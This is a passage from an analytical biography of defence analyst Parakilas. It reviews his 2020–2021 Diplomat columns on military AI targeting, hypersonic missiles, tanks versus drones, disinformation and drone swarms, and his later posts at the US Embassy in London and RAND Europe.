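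Parakilas and Bryce also claimed that talk of extreme risks often crowds out sober analysis of AI's nearer effects, citing Elon Musk's 2017 warning that AI was a bigger risk than North Korea. The best evidence on a similar claim goes against it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in which 10,800 people read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, but they remained much more worried about present problems such as bias and job losses. However, reading a few headlines is very different from seeing years of news coverage, and Parakilas and Bryce were worried about public debate and policy analysis, not individual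 fears. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not settle the effects on funding and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions a related claim, that such talk distracts by driving hype and investment, and offers ChatGPT's release as a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. The claim about crowding out therefore remains unproven. It also depended on the extreme risks being remote, and if AGI could be only a few years away, studying those risks is part of the sober analysis that Parakilas and Bryce wanted.

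## From The Diplomat to RAND Europe

After leaving Chatham House in 2019, Parakilas worked for himself. Aspenia Online called him an independent researcher and manager, while The Diplomat called him an author, consultant and analyst living in Lagos. Neither names a client, so there is almost no record of his consulting. It is also unclear when he moved to Nigeria. He used the country as an example in August 2021, when he wrote about why China was still far behind the United States in arms exports.

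Both biographies also list him as an associate of LSE IDEAS, the foreign policy think tank that published his article on Mexico in 2012, but neither gives details of the association. LSE IDEAS publishes on subjects close to his own. In one of its reports, Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) argued that NATO countries cannot learn from Ukraine's drone industry if they concede to Russia's strategic goals.

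### A column on the future of war

Parakilas wrote a column for The Diplomat about defence technology and the future of warfare. The first piece appeared on 12 September 2020. By 6 August 2021 he had published 43, nearly one a week, according to his archive on the site. The archive continues after that, so the column probably ran at least into the autumn of 2021, but the date of the last piece is unknown. He also wrote about defence budgets, climate change, airships and UFOs, but he kept returning to whether a new weapon would change war as much as its supporters expected.

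The first column, *Airborne AI* (2020), was about Agile Condor, a computer in a pod under the wing of a Reaper, an armed US military drone. A drone's sensors collect far more data than people can look through in time. Agile Condor is meant to run a machine learning algorithm during the flight, pick out possible targets for a human operator and discard the rest of the data. Parakilas noted that because the pod leaves room for weapons, one aircraft might eventually find and attack targets by itself. He expected legal and operational concerns to keep a human in control for the immediate future.

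He doubted the system was close to ready. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, had announced a flight test, but it seemed to show only that the drone could carry the pod safely. He also distrusted results from simulations. An AI pilot had recently beaten a human in a simulated dogfight between identical F-16s, but it scored several kills with its gun at point-blank range, where a real jet would have flown into its opponent's wreckage.

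Agile Condor would be most useful over a crowded city or coast, which Parakilas thought were difficult places for an algorithm. Systems built in one country have often failed at basic tasks in another, and an enemy can tamper with the training data. As in the 2018 report, he warned that people find it hard to predict a machine's mistakes, which here might include classifying an innocent person as a threat. He wanted policymakers to put safeguards on wide-scale surveillance before the technology matured.

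His objection about the dogfight is weaker now. According to GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone*, the US military has since flown an AI-controlled F-16 against a human pilot in the air, with people on board who could take over. AI for sorting intelligence has probably advanced further. Wired-Gov's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* cites claims that US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, a pace that humans could not have managed alone. Parakilas had called this kind of technology a rapid improvement but "not a game-changing moment", a judgement that looks out of date by 2026. However, the number of targets struck doesn't show how many were the right ones, which was the problem he had raised.

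A few days later he asked similar questions about hypersonic weapons in *Hype or Hypersonic?* (2020). Ballistic missiles also reach hypersonic speeds, but on a predictable path. He was interested in two newer types: cruise missiles with air-breathing engines and rocket-boosted gliders. Both fly lower, which makes them harder for long-range radar to detect, and they may be able to change course. But they have to survive extreme heat, and in 2020 they had no publicly known use in combat. He thought it was impossible to assess how well they worked.

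Parakilas was more certain that the missiles would cause problems if they did work. He repeated the 2018 report's warning that humans would react too slowly to defend against them, and added that automating the decision raised unresolved legal and ethical problems. Defenders also could not tell whether an incoming missile was nuclear. Even so, he firmly opposed automating nuclear retaliation.

Hypersonic weapons have since been used in combat, including over Ukraine, as TRENDS Research & Advisory's *Hypersonic Realms* notes. In May 2023 Ukraine used an American Patriot battery to shoot down a Kinzhal, which Russia calls hypersonic. But the Kinzhal is a ballistic missile launched from an aircraft, so its interception is weak evidence about gliders or cruise missiles. Kaushal (2025), in *The Operational and Strategic Ramifications of Hypersonic Weapons*, argued that these weapons give defenders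 less time to decide and threaten hardened targets that were previously difficult to hit, while Rostker (2025), in *Hypersonic Overhype*, argued that calls for more American funding rest on illusions about what adversaries can do. Parakilas's advice to wait for more evidence was reasonable in 2020 and still seems reasonable for gliders.

### Tanks, drones and the war in Ukraine

Parakilas published *Tanks vs. Drones Isn't Rock, Paper, Scissors* (2020) ten days into that year's war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. Azerbaijan said it had destroyed tanks and other armoured vehicles, apparently with Turkish-designed Bayraktar TB2 drones, and he asked whether this meant the end of the tank.

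Parakilas took the threat drones posed to tanks seriously. Drones had become small and quiet enough to escape notice, and "suicide" drones could destroy the air defences first. This weakened strategists' long-held assumption that a well-equipped enemy would easily shoot down slow, low-flying drones. Tanks are vulnerable from above because roof armour as thick as their front armour would make them slow and top-heavy.

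Still, he argued that a weapon that can destroy tanks doesn't make them obsolete unless something else can do their job. By the early twentieth century, naval mines could sink battleships, but a mine could not support an invasion with gunfire or serve as a flagship. Battleships lasted until aircraft carriers could both sink them and do more than they could. From the 1950s onwards, guided anti-tank missiles also led people to predict the end of the tank, but the lighter vehicles meant to replace it proved very vulnerable to cheap rockets and landmines. Parakilas therefore expected armies to keep their tanks and develop new tactics, and possibly other vehicles, to protect them against attacks from above.

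Azerbaijan routed Armenia's forces in six weeks, according to Small Wars Journal, which also cites estimates that drones now cause up to 70% of casualties in Ukraine. A Hoover Institution essay on the war in Ukraine says Ukraine uses 9,000 drones a day and concludes that combat has eliminated the massed use of armour. The National Interest's *Drones Have Not Yet Killed Armored Warfare* (2024) is closer to Parakilas's view, arguing that tanks will survive as long as countermeasures limit drones to hitting individual vehicles instead of whole platoons. By March 2026, the University of Navarra's *Tanks vs. Drones* was describing a mixture of improvised defences and new technology, roughly the kind of adaptation he expected.

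His argument about replacement explains why armies still want tanks, but it doesn't account for weapons that decline because their main mission becomes impossible. He described the tank's main mission as breaking through defensive lines and turning the breakthrough into a rout. If tanks cannot gather in large numbers without heavy losses, armies will stop trying this, even though no drone can do it for them. Judging by the Hoover essay, something like this has happened in Ukraine, where tanks remain in use but in a smaller role.

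Parakilas was more far-sighted about production. In July 2021 he argued that complex weapons might be impossible to replace quickly enough in a major war, and suggested reviving the idea of simple, cheap emergency fighter jets. Ukraine has since shown how much cheap mass production can matter, though with drones instead of jets. The Hoover essay puts Ukraine's drone output at 10 million a year.

In another column on fighter jets, from September 2020, he noted that none of the most advanced models had a two-seat version and suggested that this might not be entirely a good thing. China later built one, the J-20S. According to 19FortyFive, both China and the United States expect their most important fighters to direct swarms of drones, but the US is relying on AI to help a single pilot do it. Nobody knows yet which approach is better.

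### Disinformation and the limits of autonomy

Parakilas applied much the same scepticism to information warfare. In *Are We Fighting the Last Infowar?* (2020), published ten days before that year's US presidential election, he accepted that Russian military intelligence had very probably hacked the Democratic Party in 2016 and leaked its emails through WikiLeaks. He was much less sure that the leak had changed the result. Fewer than 80,000 votes in three states decided the 2016 election, so the leak might have mattered, but voters often misremember even which party they chose.

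He argued that governments had nevertheless built their defences around this kind of attack, which was already becoming less effective. In France, for example, Emmanuel Macron's campaign had prepared for a leak and discredited it immediately. Future attackers might have different aims and try something else.

He thought deepfakes deserved attention, but he didn't assume that the next threat would come from AI, because history offered many examples of defences falling to clever tactics instead of advanced technology. In the Toyota War of 1987, for example, Chadian troops in pickup trucks defeated Libya's much better-armed forces. He also warned that concentrating on foreign interference could hide more serious problems at home. Less than three months later, a pro-Trump crowd stormed the US Capitol over a false claim of election fraud that the president himself had spread.

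In *Militaries Are Planning for an Autonomous Revolution* (January 2021), he asked what would happen if military AI proved disappointing. He compared it with self-driving cars, which had suffered repeated setbacks despite billions of dollars of investment. If autonomous weapons went the same way, air forces that had counted on cheap drones might need cheap crewed aircraft instead, and navies might have to return to simple patrol ships for hunting submarines.

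The comparison with cars is now dated, since driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities. He also saw no reason for military decision-makers to accept a higher failure rate than civilian regulators would. That is doubtful for cheap drones, because an army can lose most of its attack drones and still benefit from using them, whereas a car that fails can kill its passengers. His argument is stronger when a weapon misidentifies its target, because it then kills the wrong people.

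His advice to plan for disappointment has more support. Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that even a total war with a power like China would not remove every barrier to military AI. Mass-producing autonomous drones, for example, would require alternatives to Chinese components that don't yet exist. Militaries would also have to redesign doctrine and training to use the drones well.

He also had doubts about AI diplomacy. In *Is an “Alliance of Alliances” Around AI Feasible?* (2021), he looked at the final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, including its call to bring in America's military allies. He thought its recommendations might be hard to carry out.

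### Swarms as the exception

*Swarms of Glory*, from November 2020, is hard to reconcile with the other columns. In it, Parakilas expected swarms of cheap autonomous robots to transform armed forces "sooner or later", and wrote that developments in China and the US suggested the remaining technical obstacles were quickly being overcome. Two years earlier, he and Bryce had thought it premature to call swarms ready for use.

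He was interested in what weapons do in peacetime. Most spend very little time in combat. The only US Navy ship in service that had sunk an enemy vessel was a 200-year-old frigate, and China had not fought a war since 1979. Governments also use weapons to send messages, for example by sailing a warship to a disputed boundary. Parakilas doubted that drone swarms would work as well for this. A thousand small drones over a parade might not look decisive, so a country might have to kill people with them before its rivals took them seriously. He also wondered whether national stories about brave soldiers could include programmers who refined a targeting algorithm.

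*Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that small swarms are now in regular use in Ukraine. Software from the US startup Swarmer lets the drones set the order and timing of their attacks among themselves. These swarms are far smaller than the formations Parakilas imagined, but he was right to expect autonomous ones. Other countries have also learned about them from actual fighting, as he feared.

This column and the one on disappointing autonomy together suggest a gloomy conclusion, that governments are most likely to ban the autonomous weapons they have least use for. Parakilas thought swarms would be very hard to ban because they offered so much to rich and poor countries alike. But if autonomous weapons failed, campaigners and the defence industry might both turn against them, because weapons that didn't work probably couldn't be used within the laws of war either. The UN deadlock in 2026 fits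 this view better than the 2018 report's suggestion that moving towards a ban could be useful.

Except on swarms, he was fairly consistent in doubting that new weapons were revolutionary. In June 2021 he argued that even drones were refinements of earlier weapons, and in July that a more useful weapon does not necessarily decide a conflict. The main weakness of his analysis is that he rarely said when he expected a technology to mature, so it is difficult to prove him wrong. In the hypersonics column, for example, he advised waiting for evidence but added that the evidence might arrive sooner than expected.

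In *The Coming Age of Strategic Annoyance* (2021), Parakilas suggested that small drones could wear defenders down by forcing them to stay constantly ready. It was one of his better predictions, and it did not depend on a breakthrough. In September 2025, drone sightings closed Copenhagen's airport for several hours without any attack, though nobody has established who was responsible.

### The US Embassy in London

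Parakilas then returned to government, joining the State Department's Political-Military team at the US Embassy in London. He probably started after the summer of 2021, when he was still writing the column, and had left by November 2025.

A US embassy's political-military team handles diplomacy on defence matters. Its members discuss military cooperation, arms sales, bases and alliance policy with the host government, and report to Washington. They work alongside the embassy's defence attachés, military officers who deal mainly with the host country's armed forces. In London, such a team would normally spend much of its time on NATO and joint weapons programmes, and after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, also on aid to Ukraine.

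His biographies cover his role at the embassy only in general terms. The International Risk Podcast describes him as working on the US-UK defence relationship but gives no rank or project. He may have been there when the invasion began, but the dates are too uncertain to tell. In that job he represented the government whose policy he had explained to foreigners as an outsider at Chatham House.

### RAND Europe

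At RAND Europe, Parakilas became research leader for Defence Strategy, Policy and Capabilities. According to the ONE Conference, he has led research, advice and wargaming for the British, Ukrainian and allied governments and for international bodies. The job draws on much of his earlier experience, including the seven wargames at Chatham House and the defence diplomacy at the embassy.

ICDS's *James Black* (2023) gives an idea of the group's usual clients. In 2023, Black, an assistant director at RAND Europe, led a similarly named portfolio of research and wargaming for European defence ministries and armed forces, as well as EU and NATO institutions. Parakilas may have taken over part of that portfolio, but the biographies do not confirm this. The organisation also works on military AI. According to RAND, Mattias Eken, a senior analyst there, has worked on the technology's risks and opportunities,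 but this is not evidence that Parakilas has.

His biographies do not name individual RAND projects or reports, so they give little information about what he found or recommended. Some of his advice is probably confidential, particularly if it concerns an ongoing war. His listed interests include the war in Ukraine, transatlantic security and the evolution of technology and warfare. The podcast's biography adds the trade in drugs and arms, the subject of his doctorate and of his work at Action on Armed Violence. He has also taught classes on the ethics of war and peace.

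Much of what he wrote in the columns may no longer reflect his views. He wrote the pieces on tanks and autonomy before Russia's full-scale invasion, and has since led work for the Ukrainian government, which has more experience of drone warfare than almost any other.

His ICDS biography, updated on 10 November 2025, is the latest dated confirmation that he held the RAND Europe post. He may well still hold it in late 2026, but his undated biographies cannot confirm this.
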